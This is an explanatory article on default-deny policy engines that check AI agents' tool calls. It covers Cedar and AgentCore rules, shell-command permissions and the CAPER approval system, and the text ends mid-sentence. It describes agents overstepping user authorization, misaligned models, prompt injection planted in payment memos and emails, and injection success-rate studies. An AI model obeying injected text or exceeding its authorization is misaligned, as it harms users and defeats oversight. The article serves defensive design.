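# Default-deny policies for the tool calls and outbound requests of AI agents

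## Agents, tool calls and the rule of refusing what is not listed

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task in a loop. It proposes an action, reads the result, and proposes the next one. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, book travel and make payments. The model can do none of this directly, because it outputs only text. It writes a request, such as one to send a payment, and an ordinary program carries it out. A default-deny policy engine checks each request against a set of rules before it reaches that program, and refuses any request that no rule permits.

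The rule of refusing what is not listed comes from the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, which ran programs from many people, and nobody could vouch for all of them. Agents bring the problem back in a harder form. A phone app has code that an analyst can read and a developer who knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs. An agent has only a request in ordinary language and makes up its program as it runs, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out.

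### The loop, and where a check fits

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and named arguments. For a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model writes a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

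Suppose an office worker types: "Refund the customer who was charged twice last week and email her a confirmation." The agent has five tools. It can read the company's payment records with `list_transactions`, pay people with `send_money`, write to them with `send_email`, load a web page with `fetch_url`, and run any command on the computer with `run_shell`. A sensible run needs only the first three. The agent lists last week's transactions, finds two identical charges of $80 to a customer named Ruth Adler, and proposes this:

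```json
{
  "id": "call_02",
  "name": "send_money",
  "input": {
    "to_account": "adler-4417",
    "amount": 80.00,
    "memo": "Refund of duplicate charge"
  }
}
```

The layout follows Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the documentation for its Claude models. OpenAI's format has the same parts, except that the arguments arrive as a string, which the harness has to parse. The user didn't name Adler or the sum. The model took both from the payment records, so the arguments can be wrong if the records are wrong or the model misread them.

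A tool call starts as a proposal from the model. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, and until the harness acts, the proposal is data that another program can inspect. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which presents a policy engine for agents, describes the loop as a short algorithm. At step *i*, the agent *A* reads the previous observation and produces an action, cᵢ = A(oᵢ₋₁). If the action is a tool call, the environment *E* executes it and returns a new observation, oᵢ = E(cᵢ). A policy engine changes only the second equation. *E* now receives cᵢ only if the rules allow it; otherwise oᵢ is an error message explaining the refusal, which the agent reads like any other result. Many engines can also return a third verdict, "ask", which passes the decision to a person. The enforcement point is where the system holds the call until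 the verdict arrives.

Shi and colleagues give two reasons for checking an agent's tool calls. All of the agent's effects on the outside world pass through them, and they have a fixed structure that a program can test, whereas the model's reasoning is free text. The same call under the same rules always gets the same verdict, whatever led the model to propose it.

The claim about effects needs care in practice. Anthropic offers versions of web search, web fetching and code execution that run on its own servers, and notes that such a call has usually finished by the time the customer's application sees it. A check in the customer's harness can then log the call but cannot stop it. A command run through `run_shell` poses a related problem because it can open network connections without another tool call.

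### How a bad call arises

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of a checking feature for its coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. One is overeagerness: the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user authorized. The refund agent might notice two more double charges from the month before and refund those as well. Another is an honest mistake about the target. Adler's two charges may have been separate purchases at the same price, or there may be two customers called Adler and the agent may pick the wrong one. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

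A third possibility is that the model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it evaluates every model for misalignment.

The remaining cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read to redirect its actions. Anyone who pays the company can write in the payment's memo line, and `list_transactions` puts that line into the prompt along with the amounts and dates. An instruction in the memo to pay refunds into a different account reaches the model in the same form as everything else. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to language models operating directly on text, with no formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

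Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds in data would not solve this, because users often want the model to follow those instructions. In Shi and colleagues' running example, the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. The agent has to follow Alice's list but ignore an instruction, in another email in the same inbox, to forward everything to a stranger.

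How often injection works depends heavily on the model and the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, which real attackers seldom can. Even a 0.5% rate is a risk when an attacker can send a thousand emails for free. Smaller and cheaper models do worse on some tests. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering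 19 models, an average of 19.6% of attacked runs ended in compromise. The rate was 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's remedy is to block the action, whichever of the four causes is at work. An advantage of checking calls is that the engine does not have to detect an injection or determine a motive, since a payment to an unlisted account fails the rules regardless of what prompted it. For the same reason, the engine cannot distinguish a mistaken $80 refund to a real customer from a correct one.

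### The reference monitor

The requirements for such a checkpoint go back to a panel that advised the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that one of these people was hostile and could run his own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson drew the list as a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations in the cells.

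Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a check that a hostile user can alter protects nothing. The system must always invoke it, since any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works. Anderson assessed the Honeywell 635, running the GCOS III operating system, against these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but GCOS suspended that confinement for most of the work it did on a user's behalf. Treating GCOS itself as the mechanism did not solve the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyze and test completely.

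All three requirements apply to the refund agent. If the rules sit in a file that `run_shell` can edit, the agent can rewrite them. If the vendor's servers execute some of the tools, a check in the harness misses those calls. The requirement that the check be small enough to verify rules out the easiest option, which is only telling the model in its prompt to refuse bad requests. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a model that correctly denies 99% of unauthorized requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to find. Nor can anyone prove how the model will treat the next input.

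Anderson took the contents of the list as given, because military clearances supplied them. An office has no equivalent to those clearances. The worker who typed the refund request may be entitled to pay anyone up to some limit. An agent that inherits her rights can do the same, although this task calls for one payment to one person. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the relevant principle "least privilege", meaning that each program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires.

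### Permission rather than exclusion

Default deny originates in another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which they call "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credit it to E. Glaser, who proposed it in 1965 and later chaired Anderson's panel. They argue that the designers of a large system will fail to think through some of the objects that need protecting. If access requires explicit permission, a user who can't reach a forgotten object will complain, and the error comes to light quickly. If access is open unless a rule forbids it, the object is exposed, and normal use may never reveal the error.

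Two versions of the refund agent show the difference. One has a denylist, a list of forbidden actions, which blocks `run_shell` and any `send_money` call above $500 or to an account outside the customer file. The other has an allowlist, a list of permitted actions, which allows all `list_transactions` calls, `send_money` calls up to $500 to accounts in the customer file, and `send_email` calls to customers' addresses. At first, the two lists treat payments identically. A month later, the payments provider adds a sixth tool, `schedule_payment`, which sends money on a chosen date, and nobody updates either list.

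| Proposed call | Denylist | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| `send_money`, $80 to Adler | runs | runs |
| `run_shell`, any command | refused | refused |
| `schedule_payment`, $5,000 to an unknown account | runs | refused |
| `schedule_payment`, $80 to Adler | runs | refused |

The denylist fails open. Its author set limits on large payments and strange recipients, but tied both to the name of one tool. The allowlist fails closed, so it also refuses a harmless use of the new tool until someone writes a rule for it, as the last row shows.

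New tools appear too often for anyone to keep a denylist current. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which outside servers offer tools to agents, and Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools during a conversation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026.

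An allowlist can still let attacks through if its entries are too broad. A rule that permits `send_money` with any arguments would allow the attacker's payment, and a rule that permits `run_shell` without conditions allows nearly everything. Anthropic found that many users of its coding agent had set up such blanket permissions for convenience. When the agent's auto mode starts, it drops the ones known to allow arbitrary code execution.

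### Counting errors

A policy engine can make two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of bad actions that it allows. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of legitimate actions that it blocks. Either rate means little without the other, since an engine that refuses everything has a miss rate of zero. The share of refusals that are errors also depends on how many of the proposed calls are bad. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 calls, of which 10 are bad, and the engine has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%. It blocks nine of the bad calls and about ten of the 990 good ones, so more than half of its refusals are errors despite the low false-block rate.

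Research on prompt injection mostly reports a third figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal. This rate depends on the whole system. An attack can fail because the engine blocked the call, because the model ignored the planted text and never proposed the call, or because the agent did nothing. In the experiments for *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt. The transcripts showed that the model had often put off payment tasks with incomplete details. The experimenters switched to a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act.

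Those experiments used AgentDojo, the benchmark on which most defenses in this field are tested. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated settings (an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and wrote 97 tasks for them, such as paying a bill from a file. For each setting they also wrote attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in its setting gave 629 security cases. Version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and all the added cases are in the office workspace. In each case, the attacker's text is placed somewhere the agent will read during the task. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to check whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the grader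 because a successful injection might take over the grader too.

AgentDojo measures the share of tasks the agent completes with no attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the attack success rate. The first measure helps reveal whether a defense also stops the agent from doing legitimate work. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the injection detector PIGuard reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but the rate was already below 10% without it. PIGuard also cut the share of tasks completed without any attack from 89.5% to 54.4%.

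Low scores on the standard attack are somewhat suspect, because the attack text is fixed and newer models resist it well. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that the tasks seldom require the agent to adapt to what it reads. New attacks generated by *AutoDojo* succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro in 8.2% of cases, a higher rate than the standard attack achieved with no defense in place. They also succeeded more often when the user left more to the agent. On the banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defense, they succeeded in 66.7% of cases where the user had left the action itself open and in 13.9% where the request specified everything. AgentDojo does not measure overeager actions or honest mistakes, since every one of its security cases involves an attacker.

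## How a policy engine decides a tool call

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a default-deny policy engine in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The engine runs outside the agent's code, so a security team can change the rules without modifying the agent, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for deciding who may do what. AWS's documentation uses a refund tool as its standard example.

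### One call from start to finish

AWS's *Policy Overview* traces a single refund through the engine. The agent proposes to refund $450 on order 12345, and its harness sends this message, shortened here:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "RefundTool___process_refund",
    "arguments": { "orderId": "12345", "amount": 450 }
  }
}
```

The message goes to a gateway, a server between the agent and its remote tools, which holds the message until the engine decides. The gateway is the enforcement point, but it covers only the tools that the agent reaches through it. If the harness runs a tool on its own machine, the call never reaches the engine.

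The gateway first identifies the caller from a signed token, which the company's sign-in service issues and which arrives with the message. In this example, the token gives the caller's ID as `user-123`, the username as `refund-agent` and the role as `admin`. The gateway rejects callers without a valid token before it consults any rule, according to AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Under Cedar's security guide, the application is responsible for verifying identities, so a rule about `refund-agent` is reliable only if that verification is.

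The engine next checks the arguments. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore generates a schema from the gateway's list of tools, in which each tool becomes an action with typed inputs. Here `orderId` is a string and `amount` is a whole number. A rule that compares `amount` with 500 would fail if the model supplied text instead of a number. Cedar can guarantee that a rule will not fail in this way, but only for requests that fit the schema. Some engines make this check a separate step. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a harness with its own policy engine, which returns a malformed call to the model as an error before it looks at any rule.

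The gateway then builds a request with the four parts that Cedar expects.

| Part | Value in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (who is asking) | `user-123`, with username and role attached | the signed token |
| Action (what they want to do) | `RefundTool___process_refund` | the model's tool call |
| Resource (what they want to use) | the refund gateway | the gateway itself |
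| Context (the details) | order 12345, amount 450 | the model's tool call |

The last column shows which parts of the request an attacker can influence. A model compromised by a prompt injection can put anything in the action and the context, but it can't alter the token. The request doesn't contain the user's original instruction, the conversation, or any record of what order 12345 cost. The resource is the whole gateway, so the order appears only as an argument.

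The engine compares the request with its rules. In the example there is only one, shown here with shorter names and the conditions in a different order:

```
permit(
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount < 500 &&
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent"
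};
```

The request satisfies every line, so the gateway forwards the call to the refund tool and passes the result back. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* gives the error message the agent would get if no rule covered its call: "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)."

Finally, the engine logs the decision. Cedar reports which rules determined the verdict and which produced errors. If a forbid rule blocked the call, an administrator can see which one. An empty list of determining rules means the call was blocked by default, possibly because nobody anticipated it.

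Operators can also use the log to test a new rule. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting in which the engine evaluates the rule on real traffic without enforcing it, and counts how often the rule would have changed the verdict. If a new forbid rule would have changed nothing over several weeks, it is unlikely to block legitimate work. The trial gives much less information about the miss rate, because ordinary traffic contains few attacks.

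### How Cedar combines its rules

A Cedar rule is either a permit or a forbid. To evaluate one, the engine first compares the request with the rule's scope, which is the part in round brackets. If the scope matches, the engine tests the conditions. All the `when` conditions must be true and all the `unless` conditions false. The outcome is true, false or an error. Cedar's documentation then gives three steps for turning the outcomes into a verdict:

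1. If any forbid rule is true, deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit rule is true, allow.
3. Otherwise, deny.

Leaving errors aside for the moment, let P₁ to Pₘ be the permit rules and F₁ to Fₙ the forbid rules, each of them true or false for a request *r*. Then

Allow(*r*) = (P₁(*r*) ∨ … ∨ Pₘ(*r*)) ∧ ¬(F₁(*r*) ∨ … ∨ Fₙ(*r*)).

The order of the rules has no effect, because "or" gives the same result in any order. With no permit rules, the first bracket is false, so the engine denies everything.

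Here are three calls by `refund-agent` under AWS's single rule. The third uses an invented tool that issues store credit.

| Proposed call | Scope matches? | Amount under 500? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `process_refund`, $450 | yes | yes | allow |
| `process_refund`, $800 | yes | no | deny |
| `issue_credit`, $20 | no | not tested | deny |

The engine denies the $800 refund and the store credit at the third step because no rule permits them. No rule forbids an $800 refund either, so a new permit could allow it. Suppose a colleague, thinking of human supervisors, writes a second permit that lets anyone with the role `admin` refund any amount. The agent's token also has that role, so the $800 refund now goes through, although nobody changed the $500 limit in the first permit. A limit in one permit doesn't restrict what other permits allow. To enforce the limit on every refund, the company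 needs a forbid rule for refunds of $500 or more, which no permit can override.

### Other orders of precedence

Many engines for agents combine rules differently. Agentao checks a few hard prohibitions first, then goes through the remaining rules in order and applies the first one that matches, so the order of the rules can change the decision. For example, if one rule allows `send_money` and another denies `send_money` above $500, the engine blocks a $5,000 payment only if the denial comes first. Otherwise, it applies the permission and never reaches the denial. When no rule matches, Agentao asks the user for confirmation if the tool's description requires it, and otherwise allows the call. Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative because it refuses malformed calls and unknown tools, but it isn't default deny for known tools.

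Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for operating cloud systems, checks its deny rules first, then its allow rules, then its "ask" rules, according to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*. Only an administrator can set a global deny rule, and an ordinary user's allow rule can't weaken it. Hooks are scripts or language-model judges that examine a call before the rules apply. If a user-defined hook returns "allow", the call runs even if a global rule denies it. Microsoft lets only administrators create hooks and logs every override.

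Azure's deny rules match tool names, and can match arguments only for tools that execute commands, so an administrator may want a more precise way to make exceptions. But because those exceptions sit outside the deny rules, reading the deny rules alone doesn't show what the agent is unable to do. In Cedar, an exception to a forbid rule goes in that rule's own `unless` clause, so readers see both together.

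| Situation | Cedar | Agentao | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow and deny rules both match | deny | the first match decides, after the hard prohibitions | deny, unless a hook allows the call |
| No rule matches | deny | allow, or ask if the tool needs confirmation | allow, unless the tool needs approval |

Azure's approval step also depends on the mode. In Autonomous mode, the agent approves such calls automatically.

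### How default deny is lost

A company can install a default-deny engine and still end up with a denylist. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an AWS tutorial, gives an example. An insurer wants to keep policyholders from calling `get_claims_summary`, a tool reserved for its own staff. Because the engine denies every call by default, the tutorial first adds a rule that permits every caller to use every tool on the gateway, then adds a forbid rule for the one exception. This works for the existing tools, but if the insurer later adds a tool that deletes claims, every policyholder can call it because the first rule already permits it.

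Narrower rules can leave gaps too, because a permit doesn't restrict arguments it doesn't mention. AWS's refund rule tests `amount` but not `orderId`, so it allows a $450 refund on an order that cost $20, or on one the company has already refunded. It also sets no lower bound, so a negative amount passes, and the result depends on the refund tool.

Wrong names cause failures that are harder to notice. AWS's own examples call the refund argument `amount` in some places and `refundAmount` in others. They also vary between two and three underscores in the middle of the tool's name, though the schema uses three. A wrong name in a permit rule soon becomes obvious because the agent can't do its work, but in a forbid rule it removes a protection without any visible effect. A forbid rule never matches if the tool name is wrong, and its condition raises an error if the argument name is wrong.

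Cedar skips a rule that causes such an error. This is safe for a permit rule, which then grants nothing, but skipping a forbid rule can let a matching permit allow the call. A test in Cedar's source code has one rule that permits everything and another that forbids requests in which a field called `bad` equals 2. The expected verdict for a request without that field is "allow".

Cedar's designers considered denying a request whenever any rule produces an error. They decided against it because an application that works well with 100 rules might start refusing every request once someone adds a 101st with a mistake in it. An application can still be stricter than Cedar because the response lists the errors, and One Cloud Please suggests that developers consider overriding an "allow" that comes with errors. This seems the better choice for a tool that pays out money, since an interruption will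 usually do less harm than a payment that a broken rule should have stopped.

An omitted argument can cause the same error as a typing mistake. Suppose the refund tool has an optional `currency` argument, and a forbid rule blocks every currency except dollars. If the agent leaves the argument out, the rule has nothing to compare and Cedar skips it. The rule's author can prevent this by first testing that the argument exists, so that the rule blocks every refund `unless { context.input has currency && context.input.currency == "USD" }`. Cedar's validator, which checks rules against the schema before use, catches both misspelled names and optional arguments that lack this test. AgentCore validates each new rule against the schema, and AWS's *Policy create and update* shows it rejecting a rule that names a nonexistent tool. A company that runs Cedar on its own gets this protection only if it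 writes a schema and keeps it up to date.

The whole engine can fail, just as a single rule can. An engine fails closed if the system refuses calls when it can't get a verdict, and fails open if the system lets them through. AgentCore fails closed in at least one common case. If an administrator forgets to give the gateway permission to consult the engine, the gateway denies every call, according to AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions*. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* reports similar behavior in Strands Agents, an open-source harness, which refuses all tools if it can't identify the caller.

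Some settings let every call through even when nothing has failed. AgentCore's logging mode can apply to the entire engine instead of one rule. The engine then logs its decision on each call, but the gateway doesn't enforce it. If an administrator forgets to switch from logging to enforcement, calls that the engine would have stopped will continue to go through. Trend Micro's *Configure Policy Engine for AgentCore Gateway* also warns that a gateway with no engine attached lets agents invoke any of its tools.

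### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

A policy engine can limit which tools an agent is offered before the model proposes a call. An agent usually begins by requesting a list of tools from the gateway, and AgentCore leaves out any tool that the rules would always deny. To find these tools, it evaluates the rules with the arguments treated as unknown. The list for a policyholder's agent would omit `get_claims_summary`. The refund agent's list would include `process_refund` because the rules permit some refunds, but the gateway may still refuse a particular one.

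Hiding a tool doesn't guarantee that the model won't try to call it, because the model may have read the tool's name in a document or guessed it from the names of other tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* therefore overstates the benefit when it says that hiding removes an entire class of risk because a model can't try to invoke a tool it doesn't know exists. Hiding does save the agent from wasting steps on calls that would fail, and it leaves an attacker fewer tools to exploit through text the model reads. But the protection comes from refusing the calls that policy doesn't allow. In Agentao, a host application can shorten the list of tools the model sees, while the permission check still applies to every call.

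Neither measure shows whether the tool itself is trustworthy. The engine checks the tool's name and arguments, but the tool's code may do something else as well, such as copying the customer file to another server, so a company can't rely on rules about arguments to contain a malicious tool. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested ways to detect such tools before they are admitted. They used eight tools based on real open-source projects and eight malicious versions with the same descriptions and outward functions. The most accurate method combined evidence from the tools' descriptions, their requests to the operating system and their effects in trial runs, and it classified 88% of the tools correctly. Adding an analysis of the source code revealed more dangerous behavior but also led the method to reject more harmless tools.

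### What analysis of the rules can prove

Testing a rule set with sample calls checks only those calls. Cedar's rules can be checked against all possible requests at once because the language is deliberately limited. It has no loops and its rules can't change anything, so a program can translate each rule into a logical formula and analyze that. AWS's tool for this, Cedar Analysis, looks for several kinds of mistake.

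Cedar Analysis finds permits that can never apply. In AWS's example, a rule allows refunds for customers whose tier is "Gold" and "Platinum", where whoever wrote it meant "or". No customer has both tiers, so the rule permits nothing. Cedar Analysis also finds conditions that are always true, such as an order quantity that is at least 100 or less than 100, and conflicts between rules. If one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers, the forbid cancels the permit completely.

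The most useful check may be the comparison of a rule set before and after a change. The analysis searches for a request *r* for which

Allow_new(*r*) ∧ ¬Allow_old(*r*)

is true, meaning that the new rules allow it and the old ones didn't. If it can prove that there is none, the change has opened nothing. AWS gives a case that a human reviewer could easily misread. A rule permits bulk discounts on orders of 50 or more items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Somebody adds a second condition to the exception, so that it applies only when the quantity also exceeds 200. The rule is now longer and looks stricter, but it allows more. An order for 73 limited-edition items used to fail and now succeeds.

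Cedar's developers modeled the language in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, and used the model to prove that Cedar denies requests by default and that forbid rules override permit rules. They use automated tests to check that the production engine gives the same answers as the model. This goes a long way toward meeting Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyze completely.

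None of these proofs can show whether the rules are the ones the company wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an example, probably by accident. It states the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less" and then gives a rule that tests `amount < 500`, which denies a refund of exactly $500. The analysis would not flag this rule, because it is valid and contradicts nothing. If someone changed `<` to `<=`, Cedar Analysis would correctly report that the new rule allows more, but it could not determine which version is right, because the English requirement is not part of its input. The same is true of the missing test of `orderId` and the colleague's permit for administrators. AgentCore can also draft rules from a description in plain English, but the same kind of mismatch can arise in that translation.

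### What the check settles

Identity is the most reliable input because it comes from the signed token, which the model can't change. The policy author still has to choose the right identifier. AWS's rule tests the username, while Cedar's guide advises against names that a company might reuse, since a new employee called Alice could inherit the old Alice's permissions. If all of a company's agents sign in as `refund-agent`, the engine also can't determine which worker's request led to a call.

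The engine can check with equal certainty whether a tool is on the list of allowed tools, whether a number is below a limit, and whether a value belongs to a fixed set, such as the account numbers in a customer file, but it can't tell whether $450 is the amount the customer is owed.

Cedar evaluates one request at a time and keeps no record of earlier ones, so ten refunds of $450 each satisfy AWS's rule. A rule that limits the number of calls therefore needs a count from outside Cedar. Classmethod's example for Strands Agents includes the number of calls so far in the context, where a rule can compare it with a limit. AWS's Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, instead lets rules refer to the agent's earlier calls, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports.

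Free text is harder to control than any of these. AgentCore's Cedar rules can compare a string with a fixed value or a simple wildcard pattern, which is enough for a currency code or an account number. But the string passed to a tool like `run_shell` is a command that can itself start other programs.

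## When an argument is itself a program

A rule for `send_money` can be precise because the tool's arguments are plain values that it handles the same way every time. The single argument of `run_shell` is code. The engine can compare the command's text with a rule, but the command's effect depends on other programs and on files the engine hasn't read.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Shall We Approve?*. A user asks a coding agent to delete a project's build files, which a compiler can regenerate from the source code, and then to recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. `make` reads its instructions from a project file called the Makefile, which defines what `clean` does. In one workspace, `clean` deletes the `build/` folder, but in another it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history. The command is identical in both, so a rule about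 its text has to allow both or refuse both.

Database queries are also code, and matching their text causes similar problems. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) present a checker that compares the text of every argument with 22 patterns typical of attacks. It stopped all 48 attacks in their own test suite and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. All six were ordinary queries that joined two conditions with "or", as database attacks also do. The suite contained only known kinds of attack, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns may miss new ones.

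### Where text and effect diverge

A shell accepts several commands on one line, so a naive rule that allows everything beginning with `git status` would also allow any command chained after it. Claude Code splits such a line and runs it without a prompt only if every part is allowed, according to Anthropic's documentation. A deny rule applies if any part matches, including a part nested inside another command. OpenAI's *Rules* states that Codex splits a line only when it consists of plain words and simple connectors. If the line contains variables, wildcards or redirection, Codex treats the whole script as one command, so a rule that allows `git status` no longer matches it.

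Some programs exist to run another program. The command `timeout 30 npm test` runs a project's tests and stops them after 30 seconds. Claude Code removes these wrappers if they're on a fixed list before it applies the rules, so a rule about `npm test` still applies. The list doesn't include tools that run a command inside a particular development environment, such as `devbox run`, so a rule that allows everything beginning with `devbox run` allows any command. Anthropic advises users to name the inner command in the rule as well. Options can also change what a program does. `find` normally lists files, but some of its options delete them or start other programs, and Claude Code doesn't let a general rule for `find` approve those options.

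A file path inside a permitted folder can also lead to a private key outside it if the path contains a symbolic link, which is a folder entry that points to another location. Claude Code therefore checks both the path the agent requested and the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, and a deny rule applies if either does. A link can change after the check, so when Claude Code opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the same place.

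As with wrong names in Cedar rules, these mismatches are more harmful in deny rules than in allow rules. If a permitted command is written in an unusual form, the user gets an extra prompt, but a forbidden command written that way may run. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program." This risk is a good reason to use default deny for shell commands, provided that the allow rules are narrow.

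### Rules that allow an interpreter

In practice, allow rules are often very broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, with 5% allowing any command and another 43% allowing an interpreter, such as Python or Node. Anthropic considers these two kinds of rule essentially equivalent because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives, and that program can read or delete files or start other programs.

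The wording is unclear about whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule opened up the whole shell, and in the second, about half did. Either way, the engine still ran for a large group of users but could block very little.

Narrowing these rules would be inconvenient because a coding agent writes many short Python programs, each with different text. A narrow rule would seldom match more than one of them, so the user would have to approve each program.

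Narrow rules don't fully solve the problem either. Even if a rule allows only `npm test`, that command runs the project's test files, which the agent may be free to edit. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that runs `git commit`, which saves changes to a project's history, from a script it wrote earlier. A check on tool calls receives the script's name but not the command inside it.

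### Running the command before deciding

Wu and colleagues' system, CAPER, avoids guessing from the text by running the command first. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network access. For each proposed shell command, CAPER goes through these steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command in the container and records the system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It holds back the command's output from the agent.
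3. It condenses the record into an effects report.
4. It gives the report to a judge model, which is a language model asked whether an action should be allowed, along with the user's task, the conversation and the command.
5. If the verdict is "allow", CAPER keeps the container as it now is and passes the output to the agent. If the verdict is "block", it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

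An allowed command thus runs only once, and the judge has assessed that run. The effects report is needed because the raw record is long and mostly irrelevant. In one experiment, the median record was 62.5 KB and the median report 0.9 KB. The report lists changed files (with the old and new text where they are small), attempted connections, output, and any reading of credentials. For output and connections, it also lists the files the same process had already read. This shows the judge what data could have been sent, but doesn't prove that any was.

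In one recorded case, a project came with a script named `check-deps.py`, which sounds like a harmless dependency check. CAPER's report showed that the script had read `.env`, a file that holds credentials, and then tried to reach outside addresses, and the judge blocked it. In another case, the user had explicitly requested a database update, but the command also deleted three tables. The deletion showed up in CAPER's report as the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. After the command was blocked, the agent made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user needed.

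Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with six existing systems on two benchmarks. One of them, *SABER* (2026), gives a coding agent ordinary requests in project workspaces where a careless or manipulated agent can do harm, such as leaking a credential or deleting data. On its 682 shell tasks, the agent caused harm in 19.7% of cases with no approval step, in 14.8% to 21.2% with the existing systems, and in 6.7% with CAPER. Wu and colleagues had corrected SABER's grading rules because they flagged some harmless commands. Under the original rules, CAPER also had the lowest rate, at 9.0%.

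CAPER lowered the harm rate on SABER, but the agent also completed fewer tasks safely (48.6%, compared with 57.4% without any approval), mainly because it gave up or stopped to ask more often. CAPER blocked 23.7% of the commands, and SABER has no harmless counterparts that would show how many of those blocks were mistakes.

The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, does include a safe version of each dangerous task. Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the requested job but also deletes or overwrites a file. The safe version has the same request, files and command, but the tool's code is harmless. The harm rate was 7.8% with CAPER and 35.3% to 94.1% with the six existing systems, and CAPER blocked one of the 102 safe tasks. A wide gap was to be expected, because all the harm in this benchmark is impossible to detect from the command's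 text. The SABER results are probably a better guide to the benefit in ordinary use.

YoloFS-Ext is more useful for finding out why CAPER works. Wu and colleagues gave the same judge model different evidence:

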